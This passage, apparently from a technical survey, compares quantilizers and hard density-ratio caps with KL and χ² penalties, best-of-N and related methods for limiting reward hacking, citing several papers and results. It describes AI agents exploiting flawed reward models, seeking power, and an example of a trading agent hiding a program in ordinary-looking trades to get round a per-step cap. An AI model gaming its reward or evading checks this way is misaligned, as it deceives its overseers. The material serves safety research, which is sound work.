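| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The quantilizer is a maximiser at q = 1/3. At q = 1, it ignores the reward and picks an outcome at random, and survival is more likely than not for all six reward functions. Averaged over the six, the probability of survival is 2/3 at every q. In this example, the tendency comes from the number of outcomes that involve survival, not from how strongly the agent optimises. Turner and Tadepalli note that a random choice satisfies their condition.

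The theorem shows that quantilizing doesn't remove the tendency if the base is uniform over outcomes, but not that a quantilizer with a human base seeks power as much as a maximiser does. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result extends to other bases, but only if every outcome in the larger group is at least as likely under the base as every outcome in the smaller group. A base in which people almost never seize power wouldn't satisfy this condition, and a moderate cap would keep such seizures rare whatever the reward function.

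The cap protects much less against kinds of power-seeking that are common among people, such as gathering money, influence or information. If plans that acquire more resources than the task needs make up a tenth of the base distribution, a 0.1-quantilizer may choose such a plan every time.

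## Whether a hard cap is better than a softer penalty

A cap limits the density ratio of every action. Developers who train language models on a proxy reward usually limit an average of the ratios instead, by subtracting a penalty from the reward. A penalty is easier to optimise, but a policy can make a rare action thousands of times as likely as it is under the base distribution and still incur only a small penalty. How much this matters depends on how large the proxy's rare errors can be.

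### Three measures of distance from the base

Write w(a) for the density ratio p(a)/μ(a). The two common penalties use averages over the actions that a policy p takes:

KL(p‖μ) = E_p[ln w]

χ²(p‖μ) = E_p[w] − 1

Both divergences are zero when the policy equals the base. Since an average can't exceed the largest value, every σ-smooth policy has a KL divergence of at most ln(1/σ) and a χ² divergence of at most 1/σ − 1, but a policy within these bounds isn't necessarily σ-smooth.

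Suppose the base takes some action with probability 0.000001. A policy raises this to 0.01 and scales down everything else in proportion. The largest ratio is 10,000. The χ² divergence is about 0.01 × 10,000, or 100. The KL divergence is about

0.01 × ln(10,000) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.08 nats,

where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. Dropping the worst 8% of actions and leaving the rest in proportion also costs about 0.08 nats, yet it makes no action more than 9% more likely. The KL divergence hardly distinguishes the two policies because it takes the logarithm of the large ratio and then multiplies it by a small probability.

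### The best policy under each limit

Under a cap, the best policy for a proxy reward U is the quantilizer, which assigns a ratio of 1/σ to the top share σ of actions and zero to the rest.

With a KL penalty, the agent maximises E_p[U] − β·KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has

w(a) = exp(U(a)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the logit rule with the base probabilities as weights, and it never rules out an action that the base takes.

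With a χ² penalty, the agent maximises E_p[U] − (β/2)·χ², and the best policy has

w(a) = max(0, (U(a) − λ)/β).

Actions below the cutoff λ get zero probability, and above it the ratio rises linearly. Again, λ takes the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If the proxy reward lies between 0 and 1, the best policy under either penalty also satisfies a cap. Under the KL penalty, no ratio exceeds e^(1/β). Under the χ² penalty, no ratio exceeds 1 + 1/β, because λ can't be below −β without making every ratio exceed 1. At β = 0.1, the caps are about 22,000 for KL and 11 for χ². As β shrinks, the cap grows exponentially in 1/β for KL but only linearly for χ².

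### How much hidden harm each limit allows

A σ-smooth policy has an expected harm of at most 1/σ times the base's. For χ², the bound comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares:

E_p[c] = E_μ[w·c] ≤ √(E_μ[w²]·E_μ[c²]) = √((1 + χ²)·E_μ[c²]).

For KL, the logarithm is concave, so E_p[t·c − ln w] is at most ln E_p[e^(tc)/w] for any positive t. Dividing by w turns the average over p into one over μ, which gives

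E_p[c] ≤ (KL + ln E_μ[e^(tc)])/t.

The softer the limit, the more the designer has to know about the harm. For the cap, the designer needs only the average harm under the base. The χ² bound requires the average of the squared harm, and the KL bound requires the average of the exponential of the harm, which a few very large harms can make enormous or infinite.

The next table shows the highest probability a policy can give one rare action under each limit. The limits are a ratio of 10, a χ² divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, so every 0.1-smooth policy satisfies all three.

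| Base probability | Most under the cap | Most under the χ² limit | Most under the KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.43 |
| One in a million | 0.00001 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| One in a billion | 0.00000001 | 0.000095 | 0.13 |

If the action becomes a million times rarer in the base, the highest probability allowed under the cap also falls by a factor of a million, but the highest allowed under the KL limit falls only to about a third of what it was. An agent that maximises its proxy would approach these limits only if the rare action had a much higher proxy reward than the others, which is the case that worries designers.

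### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) formally prove this weakness of KL in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their model, the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base, some policies have both an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

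Such a policy raises the probability of a proxy reward above a large threshold t to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence from the base is about (c/t) × ln(1/P), where P is the base probability of exceeding t. Suppose P = 1/t³ and c = 10. At t = 1,000, the policy exceeds the threshold 1% of the time and has a divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it does so one time in 100,000 and has a divergence of 0.0003 nats. In both cases the average proxy reward rises by at least about 10, although the policy acts like the base nearly all the time. If V itself is light-tailed, its average can't rise noticeably above the base's. With a light-tailed proxy for which P = e^(−t), the same gain in proxy reward would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

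A χ² penalty blocks this construction when the proxy reward has finite variance under the base. The gain in average proxy reward is then at most √(χ² × variance), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the example, the χ² divergence is about 100,000 at the first threshold and 100 million at the second. A hard cap requires a weaker condition, because it bounds the gain whenever the absolute value of the proxy reward has a finite average under the base.

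But a cap doesn't make a bad proxy useful. Kwa and his co-authors also study a quantilizer that picks at random among actions whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, so raising the threshold shrinks q. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have much heavier tails, the agent's average true reward returns to the base's as the threshold rises. If they are independent but have sufficiently light tails, and true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

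Whether the proxy's error is independent of true quality matters as much as the tails. Suppose true quality V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad actions, but for V between −1 and 1 it adds a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, but the highest scores nearly all come from mediocre actions with large positive errors. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected actions therefore approaches 1 instead of growing without limit.

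To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which score language-model outputs. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, despite a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

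These tests suggest that heavy tails don't explain why optimising current reward models eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the cause is dependence between error and quality. They also note that the low-KL policies in the theorem are only some of the high-scoring policies, and that training may not find them. Bounding the reward would prevent the heavy-tail problem, but it can also remove information the agent needs. For example, a trading agent rewarded on clipped profits would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

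### Best-of-N as a capped policy

Best-of-N automatically satisfies a hard cap, whatever the proxy reward. An action's chance of being among the N draws is at most N times its base probability, so best-of-N is 1/N-smooth.

Best-of-N sampling isn't the best policy under that cap. If the proxy reward is uniform between 0 and 1, best-of-N averages N/(N + 1), while the quantilizer with σ = 1/N averages 1 − 1/(2N). For N = 10, best-of-N averages 0.909 and the quantilizer 0.95. The ratio under best-of-10 reaches the cap of 10 only at the very top and is 3.9 at the 90th percentile, so much of the cap goes unused. Best-of-N would need 19 draws to match the quantilizer's 0.95, which would raise the cap to 19.

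The table compares four policies that each have a largest ratio of 10. The penalty strengths for the KL and χ² policies are set to give that ratio.

| Policy | Average proxy reward | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.950 | 2.30 | 9.0 |
| Best under a χ² penalty | 0.933 | 1.80 | 5.7 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.909 | 1.40 | 4.3 |
| Best under a KL penalty | 0.900 | 1.30 | 4.0 |

Each policy is best by its own measure, so the table doesn't show which limit is better, but it does show that best-of-N is close to the KL optimum. A KL-penalised policy with the same divergence as best-of-10 would earn 0.9095 instead of 0.9091. The divergence of best-of-N here is ln N − 1 + 1/N, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives as an upper bound in more general settings.

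### When more draws make the answer worse

N sets both the amount of computation and the cap. More draws raise the chance of finding a good response, but also the chance of finding one that the proxy overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out when the added risk outweighs the benefit.

Huang and her co-authors take a language model's responses to a prompt as the base distribution and a reward model as the proxy, with a mean squared error of ε² on those responses. They measure a method's shortfall, which is how far its true reward falls below that of some better policy. The shortfall depends on coverage, meaning how likely the base is to produce the better policy's responses. Average coverage C is the better policy's average density ratio, which equals 1 + χ². Uniform coverage C∞ is its largest density ratio, so the better policy is σ-smooth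 for σ = 1/C∞. The two can differ greatly, as in the rare-event example, where C is 101 and C∞ is 10,000. The researchers prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below ¼·√(C·ε²).

With rewards between 0 and 1 and enough draws, the shortfall of best-of-N is at most of order

C·ln(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²).

The first term falls as N grows because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second term follows from the cap. If we treat the squared error as the hidden harm, best-of-N can multiply its average by at most N, so the typical error of the chosen response is at most √(N·ε²).

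Suppose C = 10 and ε = 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, both terms are 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000, the second term alone is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The worst errors for a given N affect about one response in N. With N = 100, the proxy might overrate 1% of responses by 0.1, which gives ε = 0.01. The 100 draws then have a 63% chance of including at least one overrated response.

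At the best N, the shortfall is of order (C·ε²)^(1/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better in general. In the example, (C·ε²)^(1/3) is 0.1, compared with √(C·ε²) = 0.03 for the best possible method. If uniform coverage is good, the first term shrinks much faster, like e^(−N/C∞). Then about C∞·ln(1/ε) draws give a shortfall of about √(C∞·ε²·ln(1/ε)), which is close to the best possible when C∞ is close to C.

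### Pessimism at inference time

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the best policy under a χ² penalty without any training.

1. It draws N responses from the base and scores them with the proxy.
2. It finds the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these responses equals 1.
3. It draws new responses one at a time and keeps each with probability proportional to max(0, (score − λ)/β).
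4. It returns the first response it keeps, or one further draw from the base if it rejects all N.

The algorithm is pessimistic because the χ² penalty allows for the worst error the proxy might make. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's average error is at most √((1 + χ²)·ε²), so the error can be larger when the policy relies heavily on rare responses.

The shortfall is at most of order √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal and matches the best possible rate. In the example, β is about 0.003 and the shortfall about 0.03. The algorithm needs roughly 1/β draws, or about 320. Any further draws only make the sampling more accurate, because the cap depends on β rather than N. Sampling the same way from the best policy under a KL penalty can take about e^(1/β) draws, which is infeasible at this β. The main difficulty is that the best β depends on C and ε, which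 the designer usually doesn't know.

Huang's group compared the algorithm with best-of-N on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and harder mathematics problems (MATH). They generated about 20,000 responses per question from each base model and sampled from these 50 times. The table shows the GSM8K results for N = 8,192. Each cell gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, first for the pessimistic algorithm and then for best-of-N. The reward models grow in size from left to right.

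| Base model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | 0.3 / −3.1 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 5.4 / 5.7 | 4.8 / 5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.2 / −12.1 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 53.2 / 63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | 5.2 / −4.4 | 14.4 / 11.5 | 27.5 / 27.4 | 29.7 / 30.5 |

Pessimism helped most with the smallest reward model, OASST. On MATH, with Mistral-7B as the base model, it raised accuracy by 10%, while best-of-N lowered it by 20%. Across the 44 combinations of task, base model and reward model, pessimism had the higher average in 28, best-of-N had the higher average in 15, and they tied in one. With OASST, pessimism was ahead in ten of eleven cases and tied in the other, but with the largest reward model, ArmoRM, it was ahead in only four of eleven. Many of the differences were within the margin of error.

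The comparison also favours pessimism, because the experimenters used the best β for each case but fixed N at a value where best-of-N is likely to overdo the selection. They report that the two methods perform similarly when N is well chosen. Their theory predicts this for questions with right and wrong answers, because the best policy can choose among the correct answers in proportion to their base probabilities. Its density ratio is then the same for every correct answer, so C = C∞. The experiments confirm that too many draws can hurt, but they don't test the cases where χ² should have its largest advantage.

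Softening the final choice is another way to separate the cap from the number of draws. Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(η × proxy reward). A large η gives ordinary best-of-N, and η = 0 gives the base. With rewards between 0 and 1, no density ratio exceeds

N/(1 + (N − 1)·e^(−η)).

At η = 2 and N = 100, this expression is about 7, and it stays below e² (about 7.4) however large N becomes. Aminian and colleagues use its logarithm as a bound on the KL divergence, and they also bound the shortfall in true reward against the best policy. As η grows, the bound on the shortfall gives more weight to the proxy's largest errors, and for ordinary best-of-N it depends on the single largest one. A smaller η reduces this error term but increases another term, of order 1/η, that accounts for choosing less sharply. The softened version has the better bound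 when a few errors are much larger than the rest.

Aminian's group ran a small test on the 1-billion-parameter Olmo-2 model, using prompts designed to expose unsafe behaviour and another language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large N, and softening reduced the fall. But η = 2 already keeps every ratio below 7.4, so the result supports limiting the ratio at least as much as it supports softening.

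### χ² against KL in reinforcement learning

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a different kind of knowledge about the proxy. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r under the base policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their base averages. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average error by more than √((1 − r²)·χ²). The true reward therefore improves by at least

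(1/r) × (improvement in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found a tighter bound by computing the worst true reward that fits the correlation. If g is the improvement in proxy reward, the true reward improves by at least

r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²).

Under this assumption, a quantilizer can be the wrong choice. For example, with a uniform proxy and r = 0.5, the 0.5-quantilizer has g = 0.87 and χ² = 1, so it guarantees no improvement. A policy that gives each action a ratio of twice its proxy reward has the same largest ratio, 2, but it has g = 0.58 and χ² = g². The second term in the bound is then zero, and the policy guarantees an improvement of 0.29 standard deviations. The quantilizer is best when the designer knows only the average of a harm that is never negative, but a ratio that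 rises gradually with proxy reward can be better when the designer knows a correlation instead.

Laidlaw's group tested both penalties in three simulations, in a simple grid world, and in training a language model on human preferences. In the first four, they penalised the divergence between the states and actions the policy visits and those the base visits, and for the language model, the divergence between their responses. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs, using each method's best penalty strength.

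| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Either penalty was far better than none. The advantage of χ² over KL was small except in the grid world, and KL did better in traffic control and pandemic response when the experimenters penalised only the states visited. They also chose each penalty strength by the true reward it produced, which a designer couldn't see. χ² worked well over a wider range of strengths, which is a more practical advantage.

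χ² is harder to apply when nobody can calculate the density ratios directly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate them. Liu and colleagues found that the resulting policies still visited some states and actions that the base rarely or never visits, because the second network had too little training to recognise them. More training reduced these visits considerably. A hard cap that relied on estimated ratios would have the same problem.

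### Limits on each update

Many reinforcement learning methods already limit density ratios, but they measure them against the policy from just before the latest update. PPO, the most widely used of these methods, removes the incentive to change a ratio once it has moved a set distance from 1. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an explicit constraint:

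1 − ε ≤ p_new(a)/p_old(a) ≤ 1 + ε.

When the actions divide evenly around the median value, the best update multiplies the probability of each action above the median by 1 + ε and that of each action below it by 1 − ε. With 100 equally likely actions and ε = 0.2, the better half get a probability of 0.012 each and the rest get 0.008. Ao and her co-authors prove that this update never lowers the expected reward and show that PPO approximates it. Their algorithm adjusts each policy towards this update, and it generally matched or outperformed PPO on simulated robots, Atari games and language-model training.

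The constraint makes training more stable, but it does little to protect against a wrong reward, because small changes compound. After 13 updates with ε = 0.2, an action can be more than ten times as likely as it was at the start. In the example, the probability of the best of the 100 actions could rise from 0.01 to 0.46 in 21 updates. The guarantee that reward never falls applies to whatever reward the agent is given, even if that reward is a flawed proxy. To limit the total drift, the designer has to keep comparing the policy with the original base.

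Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that several recent projects left out the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. They say the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. They propose instead penalising the size of the reward's gradient with respect to the model's parameters. This steers training away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change in the model changes the reward a lot. They argue that such peaks are often errors in the proxy.

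In one experiment, a small Qwen model learned to solve GSM8K problems, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. The gradient grew as the smaller model began to exploit the judge, and the true reward then collapsed. With the gradient penalty, this didn't happen. The gradient penalty did better than a KL penalty in tests with learned reward models, rule-based rewards and AI judges.

This approach can let a model move far from its base, so it has no equivalent of the harm bounds. Its theory also assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually, and it doesn't rule out broad regions where the proxy is consistently wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also found that periodically replacing the reference model in a KL penalty with the current model led to flatter regions and more accurate rewards. After each replacement, the penalty applies only to drift from the new reference, so this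 method doesn't limit total drift either.

### The case for soft penalties

A penalty is much easier to train with than a cap. The developer can estimate the KL divergence by averaging log ratios over responses the model generates anyway, and can use each response to adjust the model. Checking a cap requires finding the largest ratio over all possible responses. If a policy exceeds the cap only on a response it gives one time in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 responses will miss it about 90% of the time. Best-of-N and rejection sampling avoid this problem by enforcing the cap as the system runs, but they require more samples for every decision.

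A penalty can also let a policy often take an action that is rare under the base policy but plainly good. Suppose an action with a base probability of one in a million has a proxy reward of 1 and every other action has a proxy reward of 0. A 0.1-smooth policy can take this action with probability at most one in 100,000, however good it is. The best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.05 takes it 99.8% of the time. Under a χ² penalty with the same β, the best policy takes it with a probability of only about one in 48,000.

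The KL penalty would allow the same exception if the high score were an error, so this flexibility helps only when the designer trusts the proxy's extreme values. If people can check the rare action separately, the designer can keep the cap and raise the action's base probability instead. Raising it to 0.1 would let a 0.1-smooth policy take the action every time and would lower the caps on all other actions by a tenth.

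## What happens to the guarantee over many steps

For a single decision, capping the density ratio at 1/σ limits expected harm to 1/σ times the base's. Over a series of decisions the ratios multiply, so the same cap can limit harm very little. MIRI noted in 2015 that Taylor had shown that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games".

### How the ratios multiply

The probability of a whole plan is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the plan's density ratio is the product of the step ratios. Chance events in the environment have the same probability under both policies, so they cancel out. With a cap of 1/σ at each of H steps, the ratio for the whole plan can reach (1/σ)^H. Over ten steps, the ratio can reach 1,024 for σ = 0.5 and ten billion for σ = 0.1.

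Suppose a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the base does each with probability 0.5. A 0.5-smooth policy can choose either action with certainty, so it can produce any sequence of trades. Over 20 minutes, it can guarantee a sequence that the base would produce with a probability of about one in a million. If another computer recorded the trades as ones and zeros and later ran the record as a program, the agent could write that program without making any unusual trade.

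The multiplication doesn't matter if each decision does its own separate harm and doesn't affect later situations. The one-step bound then holds for each decision, and so for the total harm. But once actions affect later situations, the increase in risk can compound even for a single harmful event. Suppose a corridor has ten forks, the base turns right at each with probability 0.5, and ten right turns lead to a dangerous room. The base enters the room once in 1,024 attempts on average, and a 0.5-smooth policy can enter it every time.

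### Capping steps or whole plans

A designer can avoid this by capping the ratio of the whole plan. If a ten-step plan has a cap of 10, the geometric mean of its step ratios can be at most 10^(1/10), or about 1.26. The table shows how much this cap reduces the reward when each step has its own reward, spread uniformly between 0 and 1 under the base.

| Limit | Total reward over ten steps | Largest ratio for a whole plan |
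|---|---|---|
| Follow the base | 5.00 | 1 |
| Cap of 1.26 at each step | 6.03 | 10 |
| Cap of 10 on the whole plan | 6.60 | 10 |
| Cap of 2 at each step | 7.50 | 1,024 |
| Cap of 10 at each step | 9.50 | 10 billion |

An agent earns more under a cap on the whole plan than under equal caps on the steps because the whole-plan cap lets it choose from the top tenth of plans by total reward, including plans that make up for a poor step elsewhere. However, it then has to predict the total reward of complete plans before it starts. With best-of-N, drawing ten complete plans and taking the best keeps the whole plan's ratio within 10, while drawing ten candidates at every step of a ten-step plan allows a ratio of up to ten billion.

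The reward lost by capping the whole plan instead of each step grows with the plan's length. Over 100 steps, the base earns 50, a cap of 10 on the whole plan allows about 55, and a cap of 10 at each step allows 95. With a cap on the whole plan, the gain over the base grows only with the square root of the plan's length. If the designer divides the same allowance equally among the steps, the total gain never exceeds ln(10)/2, or about 1.15, for a plan of any length.

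Equal shares are also wasteful when only a few decisions matter. If only one of the ten steps affects the reward, the agent should use the entire factor of 10 there, earning 0.95 instead of 0.60, and follow the base elsewhere. A designer can allow this by tracking the product of the ratios so far and lowering the cap as the agent uses up the factor of 10. A χ² penalty on each step would compound too, because 1 + χ² also multiplies over independent steps.

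### Limiting the time spent in each state

*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) avoids much of this problem by making an assumption about harm. The setting is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, where the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The designer knows these probabilities and has a base policy. Each state s has a proxy reward R(s) and an unknown, nonnegative penalty P(s). Rewards and penalties at step n have weight (1 − λ)λⁿ, where λ is below 1, so later steps count for less.

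Let Z(s) be the weighted share of time that a policy spends in state s, and Z₀(s) the base policy's share. The penalty averages at most 1 under the base, and a factor η converts it into units of reward. The quantilal policy is the one with the highest guaranteed average of R − ηP over all penalties that fit this description. In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state where the policy increases the time share by the largest factor, so the guaranteed value is

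Σ Z(s)·R(s) − η × (the largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s)).

This is Taylor's one-step guarantee with time shares in place of action probabilities. But the agent can't simply spend its time in the best share of states, because the environment limits which time shares are possible. For instance, it has to spend time in a corridor to reach the end.

Limiting time shares allows long plans when each step carries only its own risk. Suppose a robot moves to one of ten rooms each day and the base picks a room at random. Going to the same room for 100 days has a plan ratio of 10^100 but raises that room's time share at most tenfold, so with η = 0.005 the worst-case penalty is 0.05. In the corridor example, entering the dangerous room every time raises the time spent there by a factor of 1,024, so the worst-case penalty is 5.12, which no reward between 0 and 1 could offset.

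A quantilal policy doesn't need memory, because the guaranteed value depends only on the time shares. For any policy with memory, we can construct a second policy that, at each step and in each state, takes each action with the same overall probability as the first. Both policies then have the same distribution over states at every step. The second policy is Markov, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state and the step number.

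With the weights (1 − λ)λⁿ, the policy can also ignore the step number, which makes it stationary. Let φ(s, a) be the weighted share of time that the original policy spends in state s taking action a. A stationary policy that takes a in state s with probability φ(s, a)/Z(s) has the same time shares, because both policies satisfy the same balance equation:

Z(s) = (1 − λ) × (the probability of starting in s) + λ × (the total flow into s from all states and actions).

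For a given stationary policy and λ below 1, this equation has only one solution.

When the reward is known, there is always a deterministic optimal policy, but a quantilal policy may have to randomise. Suppose the robot must permanently choose one of the ten rooms, two rooms have rewards of 1 and 0.9, and the rest have 0. If η = 0.05 and we ignore the first step, always picking the best room guarantees 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while tossing a fair coin between the best two guarantees 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.7.

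To compute the policy, Kosoy treats the shares φ(s, a) and the guaranteed value V as unknowns and maximises V under four conditions.

1. The shares are never negative and add up to 1.
2. They satisfy the balance equation in every state.
3. They are zero in every state that the base never visits.
4. For every state s that the base does visit, V is at most the average reward minus η·Z(s)/Z₀(s).

All of these conditions are linear, so the problem is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. With 1,000 states and ten actions, it has 10,001 unknowns. Dividing each φ(s, a) by the total for its state gives an exact quantilal policy, so in this setting quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

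The guarantee assumes that each state has its own penalty, so it doesn't cover harm from a pattern of actions, such as the program hidden in the trades. The designer could include the record of trades in the state, but 20 trades would then require about two million states. Each complete record would be a separate state, so the limit on time shares would amount to a cap on the whole plan. The weights also make harm far in the future count for little. At λ = 0.99, a penalty at step 1,000 has about 0.004% of the weight it would have at the start. As in the one-step case, the penalty can't be negative, so the guarantee leaves out hidden benefits.

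### Choosing at random when some rewards are false

The quantilising agent that Everitt and colleagues tested in 2017 doesn't need a human base policy, because it settles in a random one of the N states with an observed reward of at least δ. If at most q states have false rewards, the rest of the N have a true reward of at least δ, so the average true reward in the long run is at least

δ·(1 − q/N).

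Besides the limit on corrupt states, the theorem requires that the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. It also requires that good states are common, meaning that for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

The agent has to randomise over states rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to a sound state with reward 0.99, and 99 other actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An ε-greedy or softmax learner spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state, because most random actions lead there and the observed reward there is higher. The quantilising agent randomises over the two states, so it chooses each one half the time.

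In most tasks, an agent can't collect reward by staying in one place. Choosing at random among policies with high observed reward, the obvious extension to such tasks, can fail badly if a corrupt state has many routes in and out, because most of the highest-scoring policies may get their reward there.

Everitt and his co-authors therefore require the candidate policies to get their reward from separate sets of states. Each state in a policy's set must contribute at least δ/k to that policy's average observed reward, where k is the number of states in the set. The agent picks a state at random from all the sets and follows the policy whose set contains it, so a policy with 20 states is twice as likely to be chosen as one with ten. The same formula then holds, with N as the total number of states in the sets.

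This guarantee is often weak, because time spent travelling between rewarding states lowers δ. If an agent goes round a loop of ten states and only one of them gives a reward of 1, δ can be at most 0.1. The general agent is also impractical, since it first has to estimate the value of every stationary policy. A grid of 25 tiles with five actions has about 3 × 10^17 deterministic stationary policies.

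The 2017 experiments tested only the simple agent. One tile in 25 on their grid was corrupt, so the theorem's threshold is 1 − √(1/25) = 0.8. The guarantee is 0.8·(1 − 1/N), where N is the number of goal tiles plus the corrupt tile. The next table compares the results at this threshold with those of a softmax version of Q-learning.

| Goal tiles | Softmax, observed / true reward | Quantilising agent, observed / true reward | Guaranteed true reward |
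|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.94 / 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.66 / 0.11 | 0.92 / 0.77 | 0.64 |

Softmax did poorly throughout, so randomness alone was not enough. The quantilising agent exceeded its guarantee with four goal tiles and came within sampling error of it with two, but fell far short with one. The observed rewards did not reveal the shortfall, since they were highest where the true reward was lowest.

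The same paper describes a remedy that relies on information instead of chance. The agent may be able to learn about a state's reward while it is somewhere else, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. It can work out the true reward if one of the places where it gets these reports is known to be reliable, or if there are more than 2q such places. With more than 2q, the majority must be right because at most q reports are false.

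### Asking for help when mistakes are irreversible

An agent that visits every state before choosing one is safe only if no state is a trap. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue that when a mistake can be irreparable, the agent should ask a mentor instead of learning by trial and error.

Plaut and his co-authors also set a stricter goal than a limit on the ratio of harms. They want the agent's total risk to exceed the mentor's by an amount that tends to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Suppose people cause a catastrophe in one decision out of a million, so that 100,000 decisions carry a total risk of about 10%. A policy that obeys a cap of 10 at each decision could have a total risk of 63%.

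In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it in every round. The agent never sees the payoffs. It can generalise only because similar inputs call for similar actions. Using the mentor's action from another input lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. This assumption is called local generalisation.

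Local generalisation alone does not prevent catastrophe if the agent asks in a vanishing share of rounds. Plaut and his co-authors prove that in the worst case the agent's probability of catastrophe then tends to 1, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the range of inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking in one. A wrong action is only slightly dangerous, but the agent has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked, so these small risks add up.

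For example, with a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, at least 90% of the sections contain no question. In those sections, the agent guesses wrong about half the time, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of 0.000025. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the rounds is about one in 80,000.

This construction requires a mentor whose policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Either the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs come from σ-smooth distributions, or the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force. The σ-smoothness cap applies to the inputs, not to the agent's policy.

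The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy's choice differs from the mentor's. It usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights. It asks the mentor in a small random share of rounds, and whenever the mentor has not yet taken the proposed action on a similar enough input. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the danger of each one. As T grows, both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks the mentor tend to zero.

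The sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), covers agents whose actions change their later states and who never get a fresh start. Without help, this problem can be hopeless. If one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, the agent cannot know which to take. With a mentor, and under similar assumptions, the gap between the mentor's total reward and the agent's grows more slowly than T, as does the number of questions the agent asks.

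The proof builds on the earlier problem. Each time the agent acts differently from the mentor, it may shift the probabilities of its later states. If these shifts add up to R, they can lower the agent's reward by at most R per step, or about T·R over T steps. An algorithm that makes R tend to zero therefore loses a share of the available reward that also tends to zero.

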